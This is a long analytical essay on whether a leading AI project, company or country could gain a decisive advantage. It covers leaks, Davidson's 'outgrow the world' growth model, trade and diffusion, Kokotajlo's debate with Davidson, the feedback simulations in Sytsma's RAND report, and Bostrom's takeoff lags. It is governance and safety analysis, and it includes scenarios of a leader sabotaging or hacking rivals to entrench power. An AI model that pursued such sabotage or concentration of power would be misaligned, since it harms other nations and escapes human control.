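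They probably would not need so long. Even knowing how to build a bomb, the Soviet Union still needed uranium and the plants to process it, whereas someone who steals a trained AI model can run it on any suitable computers they already have. It is also unclear how much the spies contributed. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they most likely sped up the Soviet programme, but the country could have built a bomb within a few years without them.

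That study also suggests that spying will matter less for AI if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power and data, not better methods. A rival without the chips to use stolen methods would then gain little from them. But the leader would also gain little from keeping its methods secret, and Kokotajlo's model, in which progress consists of ideas, would leave out the main source of progress. Spies may also be able to pass on practical engineering know-how, though unwritten know-how takes more ingenuity to convey.

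A commenter on the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argued that slow leaks could make a decisive advantage quite likely after all. Kokotajlo agreed that slow leaks would help the leader, but he did not know whether they would help enough to outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than it was in the past.

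In 2025 he was still defending the view that leaks happen at a human pace, in a discussion of Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well. The speed of copying depends largely on who does it. Human engineers may take as long as they do now to understand a stolen system, but a rival with good AI could set thousands of copies of that AI to work on the problem and might need only weeks. Leaks are therefore most useful to projects already close to the leader. If a rival has fallen far behind, its AI may not be able to make sense of a stolen system before the leader has replaced that system with something better.

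## The case that accelerating growth widens a lead

Davidson has applied Kokotajlo's analogy, in which two cars accelerate up a ramp, to whole economies. In an August 2025 essay published by Forethought, the research organisation he works for, he asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Its economy would keep growing faster than the others until it produced nearly everything. The country would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm to do this.

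This possibility is a problem for the crowded-world argument because rivals can become irrelevant without any sudden jump in output. Output grows smoothly everywhere, and everyone can watch it happen. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and he deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### Why the larger economy pulls away

Steady exponential growth keeps the relative sizes of economies fixed, but Davidson expects growth to become superexponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. He thinks that once machines do the work, a country could keep speeding up its growth by spending extra output on more machines, which would produce still more output. He notes, however, that most economists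 do not expect AGI to speed growth up much.

His charts use the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Output follows this path if the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so that a country with twice the output grows at twice the percentage rate. The result is easier to see if we turn both sides upside down:

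1 ÷ Y(t) = 1 ÷ Y₀ − k·t.

1/Y falls by k every year in every country, so the difference in 1/Y between two countries never changes. For economies of 60 and 40, that difference is 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. When the first economy becomes infinitely large, its 1/Y reaches zero and the second's reaches 1/120, which means the second economy has grown to 120, three times its original size.

Suppose the larger economy starts out growing at 3% a year, so the smaller one starts at 2%.

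| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy stays about 17 years behind the larger one. The gap in size hardly grows for the first 20 years, and most of the increase comes in the last few.

No real economy becomes infinite, so the outcome depends on how much economies grow before they reach limits. A leader that starts with 60% of output has 98% by the time it has grown 100-fold. A leader that starts with 51% has only 84% at that point, and the rest of the world has grown about 20-fold. In the equation, a leader with a bare majority therefore wins only if growth keeps accelerating for a very long time.

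Davidson also gives a rougher calculation. If the leader's economy is 50% larger than a rival's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large as the rival's, or more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson finds it plausible that machines and infrastructure could double in weeks near the limits of technology.

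### Whether growth has to keep accelerating

Automation might make growth much faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. If machines only copied themselves and technology did not improve, growth would settle at a fast but constant rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish capital that can "self-replicate", because AI replaces the workers who used to limit production, from capital that can "self-improve", because AI also discovers new technology. They conclude from the economic literature that sufficiently advanced AI would probably allow capital to do both.

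It is uncertain how fast a fully automated economy would grow. An essay published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, assumes growth would settle at about 18% a year, a figure from a 2024 economic model. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 study that uses data on what 398 American industries buy from one another, finds that such an economy could double in about a year with today's production methods.

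Even if growth eventually becomes constant, the leader may still pull far ahead of its rivals. A 14-year lead makes the leader 1.5 times as large as its rivals at 3% growth and 10 times as large at 18%. If growth rises from 3% to 18% while the lead stays at 14 years, the leader's relative size grows almost sevenfold before it levels off. With annual doubling, the leader would be about 16,000 times as large. So Davidson's conclusion depends little on whether growth accelerates forever but heavily on the lead staying the same length, and his main objections are to that assumption.

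### Trade

His equation treats each country as if it grew only from its own resources, but countries that trade freely share much of what makes them grow. In the extreme case, each country's growth rate depends on the combined output of all the countries trading with one another. Two economies with 60% and 40% of that output would then grow at the same accelerating rate and keep those shares. So superexponential growth increases the leader's share only if the leader also keeps the benefits of its size to itself.

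This makes the trading bloc the relevant unit. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it refused to trade and everyone else traded with one another, the other 75% would grow faster under the equation. By the time their output grew without bound, America's would have risen only from 25% to 37.5% of initial world output. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than 50% of world output to outgrow the rest. The same threshold applies to Christiano's argument about a company that hoards its technology.

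Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way past 50% of world output by trading with the other countries one at a time. Its bargaining position would be weak, because if it refused to trade, it would shrink relative to everyone else. Dividing the gains so that every country keeps its present share would also seem natural and fair. He points out that trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

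But the AI transition itself might take a leader past 50% of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the present ratio of 1 to 3 between the US and the rest of the world would become 8 to 3, giving the US about 73% of the total. China, which produces about 20% now, would reach two thirds with the same increase. Britain is a weak precedent, because its rise took four centuries, much of it before industrialization, and other countries then copied its industry. It produces only about 3% of world output today.

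An alliance would start with a larger share of world output than a single country, so it would need to gain less. By Davidson's count, the United States and its allies already produce more than half. The shares he lists add up to 50.5%, so the majority depends on counting every member, including the whole European Union.

The trade objection makes premise 4 of the crowded-world argument, that near-peers acting together are stronger than the leader, easier to satisfy. The premise seemed to require rivals to share their secrets or fight side by side. Against a leader that relies on economic growth, they only need to keep trading with one another and together produce more than half of world output.

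### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country with more than half of world output might still be unable to leave the trading system. No country makes advanced computer chips alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best chips. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what these companies know.

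Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of world output before, it still has more than half afterwards and can then outgrow the others. It could also separate gradually, so that its output grows more slowly for a while but never falls. If output doubles every year, or even every week, it would soon recover the lost growth. A leader that can credibly threaten to leave might also get trade terms that let it outgrow the others without leaving.

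The example assumes that everyone loses equally, which favors the leader. Suppose instead that the leader starts with 60 of the world's 100 units of output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses only one-third. The leader then has 20 units against about 27 and has lost its majority. The leader therefore needs more than half of the output that remains after the break, and if it depends on many foreign suppliers, it may need considerably more than 50% beforehand.

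### Technological diffusion

Davidson is most impressed by a third objection, that countries behind the leader can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when it used more computing power to answer. When a company rents out its AI, customers can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

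Suppose the rest of the world, treated as one economy, needs C years to copy anything the leader does. By the earlier formula, the leader is then 2^(C/T) times as large, where T is the doubling time of output. To have 90% of world output, the leader must be nine times as large as everyone else together, which takes about 3.2 doublings. Copying would have to take about 3.2 years if output doubles every year, but only about 3.2 months if it doubles every month.

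To prevent diffusion, the leader's government would also have to forbid thousands of deals that are profitable for its own companies. An American company that sells a new technology to a German one gets the full price. But the sale also helps other countries learn how the technology works, which reduces America's share of future output, and that loss does not appear in the seller's accounts.

Davidson expects the temptation to be enormous, because AI supplies thinking, while most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. In his example, American AI systems instruct workers in Germany on how to build robots with the machines they already have. Competition between American AI companies might leave much of the profit with the Germans. The first robots and the robots they built would all be in Germany. He therefore expects most manufacturing after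 AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the country is far ahead in AI.

However, catching up may be harder than it was in the past. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that poorer countries have mainly caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their underused workers more productive, and that full automation removes this opportunity. That weakens the comparison with Japan and China. But a country without underused workers could still copy a robot design.

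So the leader would need more than half of output, a willingness to accept slower growth for a time, and enough internal discipline to stop its technology spreading. Davidson doubts that today's United States would make the effort, since shutting out other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values and make them poorer. He thinks a small group that had seized power might try, especially if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy for it. He thinks it more likely that a bloc of democracies would try to outgrow authoritarian states, because export controls on AI chips have already begun the process. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same if China took the lead.

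### Later splits and the resources of space

If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone asked to join the first bloc therefore has reason to worry about being left out of the second. A country in an alliance with a bare majority has the same reason to worry.

This objection makes it harder to assemble a bloc that reaches the 50% threshold, but does not raise the threshold itself. Davidson replies that members might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding commitments. He puts more weight on two other replies. The first is that a shared ideology such as democracy might unite the bloc without giving any subgroup a similar reason to break away. The second is that a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from splitting off. One commenter doubted the second reply, because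 a government's power over its richest citizens depends on the rest of the population, which might have little left to bargain with.

Growth would also stop eventually, at the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up with the leader. The leader could make its position permanent by claiming most of the solar system while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system's resources, because the others would see what was at stake. If it could not, expanding into space would only preserve an advantage it already had.

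A leader might need far less than 99% of output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from countries having doubled their output about every 30 years. But doubling output amounts to a 30-year lead only if the extra output comes from better technology. American output is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, yet the United States is not 90 years ahead in technology.

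### One company against the world

Davidson added an appendix on whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. He thought it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, then using its better software to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. By then AI would do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor.

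Thinking alone does not produce goods, so the company would also need most of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and infrastructure. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to buy a little and use it to build more before a rival developed equally good AI.

He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine more months. Doubling every month gives $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, which is enough. But Davidson estimated that the doubling time just after AGI would be about one year. At that rate, $1 trillion becomes about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years.

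*The AI Industrial Explosion* supports his caution. It finds doubling times of nine months to 1.2 years if everything is reinvested, after allowing for the cost of robots and computers, worsening mineral deposits, more expensive energy and construction delays. Even with free labour and every factory running without a break, capital could not double in less than six months by present methods. An economy also needs the right mix of industries to grow this fast. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to 17%, and the study's second part estimates that the shift to the new mix would take a few years. The study assumes no new technology beyond full automation, though, and a company with a monopoly on superhuman AI would hope to invent some.

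Davidson changed the calculation after a commenter on Forethought's essay asked why he used the doubling time just after AGI. He had reasoned that once the rest of the world had AGI too, its larger stock of capital would let it build more, learn more from building, and stay ahead. He decided that the relevant moment comes later, when the software intelligence explosion ends and rivals can match the company's AI. By then the company would have had much better AI and more time to experiment with robots.

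The commenter also noted, correctly, that capital need not double every month from the start. The first doubling could take 2.4 months if growth sped up steadily, becoming twice as fast after every three doublings. By the end of the nine months, capital would then be doubling about every ten days.

In Davidson's revised scenario, a company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double in about a month at first and faster later. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would end up with $16 trillion, or 4% of the $400 trillion it has to beat. If growth sped up as the commenter described, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly robots improve robot production, which nobody has measured. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, but less confidently than before.

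Kokotajlo suggested counting capital by how useful it is for further growth, which would lower the target. Much of the $400 trillion is in things that cannot help build robots. If only a tenth of it counts, a company with $250 billion needs 7.3 doublings instead of 10.6, and it could reach the target in six months if its capital doubled every 25 days.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In the comments on Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about whether copying would speed up, but they were imagining different rivals. Davidson assumed that both sides had AI of similar quality, while Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superhuman AI and rivals with only human engineers or much weaker AI. Davidson added that someone who copies starts with extra clues, such as the finished product.

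Davidson then described a case in which China's AI is six months behind that of the United States, and European companies use both. Kokotajlo said the value of the Chinese systems depends on how fast AI is improving. He referred to *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and makes rapid progress. At the point in the scenario when AI makes research on algorithms 100 times faster, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers.

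Davidson estimated that in such an explosion, effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would grow about a millionfold in six months, doubling about every nine days. He guessed that this might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also much smarter, perhaps by twice the difference between a typical expert and a top one. A millionfold lead in effective compute would thus mean about 4,000 times as much thinking, plus a gain in quality that is hard to quantify. Davidson agreed that with a gap this large, German companies using Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up.

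He did not agree that they would have to use Chinese AI. If two American projects were about equally advanced, each would want German customers, and those customers could use the best available AI to copy American products. A single project developing all the new technology itself would have good reason to forbid this. But a project that only sold AI to other American companies would lose little by also selling to their German competitors. Davidson concluded that either one project outgrows the whole world, or the American government has to restrict trade severely so that other American companies share in the growth and foreign ones do not.

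Kokotajlo also expected spying to become much less effective, because no human would know the important secrets and it would be easier to keep AIs from leaking them. Davidson accepted this but thought spies had never accounted for much diffusion compared with what companies publish and sell.

Their other main disagreement was about what happens when the gains from better software run out. Davidson expected the rivals to reach AI of about the same quality within months, which would give them time to recover if building up industry takes many more years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that by the time the rivals had equally good AI, the leader would already have more than half of the capital that matters and could stop trading with them.

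We can check how fast industry would have to grow for Kokotajlo to be right. In the table, we use each country's share of world output as a rough guide to its share of capital, and assume everyone else's capital stays the same.

| Leader | Starting share | Doublings needed to match everyone else | Doubling time needed to do it in six months | Time needed if capital doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
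| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 1.6 years |
| China | 20% | 2 | 3 months | 2 years |
| A country of Israel's size | 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days | 7.6 years |
| A company with $1 trillion | 0.25% | 8.6 | 21 days | 8.6 years |
| A company with $250 billion | 0.06% | 10.6 | 17 days | 10.6 years |

Davidson found it hard to say whether capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. A doubling time of about three months would be enough for a superpower. Kokotajlo made a much stronger claim, that even Israel might outgrow the world from a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He admitted that his first version of this example failed because the United States has so many more chips that it would quickly catch up, and he then simply assumed the six-month lead. He also thought there was a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superhuman AI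 could design and build nanobots, microscopic machines, within three months. Davidson agreed with the "more than 5%". If AI did build nanobots that quickly, estimates based on present-day factories would be of very little use.

The suppliers could also resist. If the leader refused to pay ASML a large part of the gains, ASML could wait six months and sell its machines to the next project. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or go to its suppliers. Davidson answered that such companies keep their most valuable knowledge offline and in people's heads, and that rebuilding their factories would take months even with far better AI. That delay would be too long for a leader only six months ahead.

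Kokotajlo answered that the leader would act before the six months ran out. A project with superhuman AI would know when its rivals were due to catch up, and could sabotage them or persuade the government to merge their chips into its own project in the name of beating China. Davidson objected that cyberattacks are illegal and might be detected, that legislation is slow, and that governments dislike private monopolies on critical technology. Still, he thought that a leader able to hold rivals back for years would have a massive advantage, and he called this probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. But holding rivals back means giving up the most attractive feature of outgrowing the world, that the leader never had to do anything hostile. Once the leader starts sabotaging other projects, its rivals could detect the sabotage and would have a reason to respond.

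## The case that feedback, not the head start, decides

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether rivals would copy a leader's advances faster than the leader could make new ones. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) modelled this question with two competing countries or blocs. He concluded that whether a lead grows or fades depends on the feedbacks between AI, its use in the economy and the hardware it runs on. The head start affects how soon a growing lead becomes overwhelming, but not whether it grows.

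He uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean that a lead reinforces itself and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes where the competition is heading, so a leader could in principle have such an advantage while only slightly ahead.

### Three gaps

The model's variables are the leader's advantages in AI quality (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z), and in hardware (h). Each advantage, or gap, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Under steady growth, the quality gap is 0.69 × L/T, where L is the lead time and T is the doubling time, so each doubling by which the leader is ahead adds 0.69 to the gap.

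With x′ for the yearly change in x, and simpler letters for some of the report's symbols, the equations are:

x′ = head start + a·x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = head start + b·z + ρ·x − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = head start + c·h + μ·y

- The head-start terms are temporary advantages from outside the model, such as better laboratories or friendlier regulation. They differ between the equations and die away when the head start ends.
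- The numbers a, b and c are each gap's effect on itself. If a is negative, rivals catch up in quality by copying. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying can offset, as in an intelligence explosion.
- β is learning by doing. A bloc that uses more AI gets data and experience that improve its AI, but only to the extent that it has the hardware to run it.
- ρ is the effect of quality on use, since people adopt better AI more widely.
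- τ is how strongly a hardware shortage holds back use.
- μ is how much of an advantage in income (y) the leader turns into more hardware.

If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + min(z, h). If it responds slowly, the same advantages take years to have their full effect on income.

### When a lead fades

To see what happens after the head start ends, Sytsma sets those terms to zero. When hardware is plentiful, every gap shrinks to nothing if

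a + b < 0 and ab > βρ.

The first condition says that the quality and deployment gaps, taken together, tend to fade on their own. The second says that this fading is stronger than the loop in which better AI leads to wider use and wider use leads to better AI. When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income and hardware instead, and the conditions become

b < τ, a + c + μ < 0 and a(c + μ) > βμ.

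Slow investment does not change the two conditions for plentiful hardware. With scarce hardware, the report lists more conditions for slow investment, but within its parameter ranges they reduce to the same test, which is that a must be negative and a(c + μ) must exceed βμ. Slow investment therefore delays divergence but does not prevent it.

We can apply these tests to two of the report's examples. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much with scale, advantages fade quickly, and the links between the gaps are weak. In the "development flywheel", advantages also fade quickly, but using AI makes it much better, and better AI gets used much more.

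| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β, ρ and μ | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware: ab and βρ | 0.0625 > 0.005, fades | 0.04 < 0.81, grows |
| Scarce hardware: a(c + μ) and βμ | 0.06 > 0.0005, fades | 0.02 < 0.09, grows |
| Time for the gap to halve or double | halves in 3 to 4 years | doubles in 1 year (plentiful) or 4.5 years (scarce) |

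The gaps are logarithms, so halving a gap reduces the leader's advantage to its square root. At the scaling wall, a leader whose AI starts out four times as good has AI that is twice as good after three or four years. In the flywheel with plentiful hardware, a leader whose AI starts out twice as good has AI that is four times as good after about a year and 16 times as good after two. A hardware shortage slows this growth a lot but does not reverse it.

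The flywheel shows that a lead can grow without self-improving AI, though β = 0.9 is a very strong assumption. That value implies that a bloc using twice as much AI as its rival would pull ahead in quality by about 87% a year from that experience alone. Sytsma acknowledges that neither β nor ρ has any empirical precedent.

The equations also show why the head start matters so little. Suppose the gap, measured in logarithms, grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year. A leader that starts 10% ahead is 100 times ahead after 7.8 years. One that starts 21% ahead, which is twice the gap, gets there only 1.4 years sooner. If the feedbacks are weak, the gap shrinks and any lead disappears. Davidson's leader needed more than half of world output, but here a lead of any size is enough if the feedbacks are strong.

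So if the feedbacks are strong, near-peers do not stay near-peers, however evenly matched they were at the start.

### How often a lead became overwhelming

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of investment. Each run drew its parameters at random from wide ranges and lasted 20 simulated years. The leader and follower began with equal incomes, and he marked the runs in which the leader's income became 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio, the leader's income must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for the whole period.

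| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Reaches 100-fold (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long barely changed how often the lead faded, but it raised the share of runs that reached the 100-fold mark within 20 years. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start gave the leader a sevenfold advantage in quality, in use and in hardware before the feedbacks had added anything.

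The remaining runs, between 16% and 38% depending on the combination, diverged without reaching the mark. In those runs the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A growing lead can therefore count as a decisive economic advantage in principle while the follower remains a serious competitor for decades.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached the mark, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*, meaning that better AI accelerated its own improvement. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two by the development flywheel alone, because a growing flywheel usually runs short of hardware. Sytsma's own summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and about 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs with self-reinforcing AI took about three years.

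These percentages depend on the ranges from which he drew the parameters, so they are not probabilities. He drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62.5% of runs, and a positive *a* fails the tests for both plentiful and scarce hardware. About 78% of the runs with a positive *a* reached the 100-fold mark, compared with about 5% of the others, so the choice of range largely determined how many runs diverged. If the range had been −0.30 to 0.10, *a* would have been positive in only a quarter of runs.

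The ranges also show how much hardware shortages help the follower. If hardware were always plentiful, only about 5% of draws would pass the tests for convergence. Under the tests for scarce hardware, about a fifth would, close to the share the report found. Sytsma emphasises that scarce hardware can protect a leader that reinvests its income, and this happened in 80 runs. But over the whole range of parameters, scarcity more often kept the two sides level.

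### How strongly AI improves itself

Since so much depends on a, it matters where its upper value of 0.50 comes from. Sytsma builds it in four steps:

1. Better software recently doubled effective compute about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms.
2. Automating AI research might multiply this rate by between three and six. He takes four, so the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year.
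3. He assumes that half of software progress improves the general quality of AI, which leaves 2.1.
4. He assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by rivals, which leaves about 0.53. He rounds this down to 0.50.

The speedup estimate comes from earlier work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, and studies of where AI progress comes from give the one-half figure some support. The one-quarter figure, for the share of the extra speed that survives, has no such support, although it matters most to a dispute about copying. If only a tenth of the extra speed survived, *a* would be at most 0.21, but if half survived, it could be 1.05.

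The calculation gives the amount by which the quality gap grows each year, whatever its size, but the model multiplies this result, a, by the gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's AI is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With an a of 0.5, the model adds only about 0.05 to the gap in the first year for a leader 10% ahead, but more than 2 for a leader 100 times ahead. It therefore probably understates how fast a small lead would grow and overstates how fast a very large one would.

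A defender of the crowded-world argument can object, more fundamentally, that Step 2 assumes only the leader automates AI research, and that the simulations then keep *a* fixed for 20 years. A rival six months behind would presumably automate its own research about six months later. The leader would gain a lot in those six months, perhaps more than its rival could ever recover, but after that both would have the extra speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how far agreements can restrain AI development, comes closer to this situation. Its follower starts six months behind, does its own research with the same research productivity as the leader, and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by diffusion. Keeping research and diffusion separate makes it easier to see which of them changes the lead, whereas the RAND model combines them in *a*.

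### What a follower could do

Sytsma took the runs that reached the 100-fold mark, went back to the moment when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and tried two policies from there. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and obstructs its supply chains, so that its AI improves more slowly and its income buys less hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the leader below the mark for the rest of the 20 years.

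| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the mark by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing AI and 6.9 years without.

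The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing AI partly because they make only small changes. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, but *a* can be as high as 0.50, so denial seldom brings it below zero. A policy that did would turn divergence into convergence in most cases. It is unknown whether any real policy could do this.

The report also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing AI, in which strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate.

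It is also unclear how the follower would carry out these policies. It would have to cut the leader off from chips and supplies, though its economy is a fifth the size of the leader's when the policies begin. It could do so only if it, or countries that sided with it, controlled something the leader could not quickly replace. The model does not include suppliers or third countries, so we cannot use it to determine whether they would help.

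### Peaceful competition between two blocs

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that adding AI then raises output less while people still do much of the work. A decisive advantage remains possible, but its timing would probably change. He also notes that the fixed parameters are a simplification. If followers copied faster as they fell further behind, a gap that would otherwise keep growing could level off at a very large size.

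The two blocs do not choose their strategies, form alliances or fight. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), a later RAND paper by Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models some of those choices. It examines when two states would both restrain their AI development, and finds that checking on each other deters less cheating as AGI appears to get closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could itself drive an all-out race. Anyone who read the simulation percentages as forecasts would expect such an advantage.

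The model also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, so it doesn't cover a misaligned AI as the leader. And it measures income rather than power. A bloc with 100 times its rival's income could surely outspend it on weapons, but the rival might still be able to deter an attack. Conversely, a leader that could seize control within months would not need to wait for a 100-fold income lead, which typically took about ten years to develop in the model.

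## The case that the size of the lead matters little

In Sytsma's account, leaders pull ahead over years, but others expect the decisive stage of AI development to take weeks or even hours. If they are right, a rival one month behind is hardly better placed than one a year behind, because the leader will have finished that stage before either starts it.

### Takeoff time and the lag between projects

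In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave one of the first explicit conditions for a single winner, which compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier session of Grace's reading group, explains that his takeoff runs from human-level AI to "strong superintelligence", which exceeds the combined ability of human civilization.

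To estimate the lag, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The loser was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, four with satellites, one with human spaceflight, four with intercontinental missiles, and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads.

| Takeoff | Duration | Compared with these lags | Bostrom's conclusion |
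|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | Much shorter | Two projects are very unlikely to take off at the same time |
| Moderate | Months or years | Similar | It could easily go either way |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Much longer | Several projects very probably take off together |

All six races involved a lot of hardware. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might resemble AI more closely, but mathematics has lags too. In the early 1970s, cryptographers working for the British government knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects much internet traffic. Academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

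He also thought that a project watching the leader closely might still need many months to switch to a better approach. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted this, because a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing.

Two projects' takeoffs can overlap and still leave the leader far more capable than its rival. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. An AI needs nine months to reach the "crossover", where it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thought would give the leader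 a decisive advantage.

He also gave a simple model of what happens after the crossover:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In his illustration, people double the AI's ability every 18 months until the crossover, and recalcitrance keeps falling as the AI gets better. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and in just under 18 months the AI is 1,000 times as capable as it was at the crossover.

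We can add a rival that follows the same path one month or six months behind:

| Time since the leader's crossover | Capability ratio, one-month lead | Capability ratio, six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 17 months | 2 | 8 |
| Just under 18 months | 40 | 260 |

By the end, both leads look overwhelming, so their original size makes little difference. But the rival one month behind stays at least half as capable as the leader until about the last month. If it can see what is coming, it has well over a year to respond.

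*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treats fast takeoff as Bostrom's major argument that a superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. If takeoff lasts days or hours, existing institutions have no time to stop it. His one-year example shows that the whole takeoff doesn't have to be that fast, but the last part must be fast compared with the lag, and the leader must use the time.

### A pile that goes critical

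Yudkowsky also expects an abrupt outcome, and his argument doesn't require any measure of AI progress to jump. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, he accepted that people can always find something that improved smoothly, but argued that the consequences can still be abrupt. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal about its benchmark scores, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

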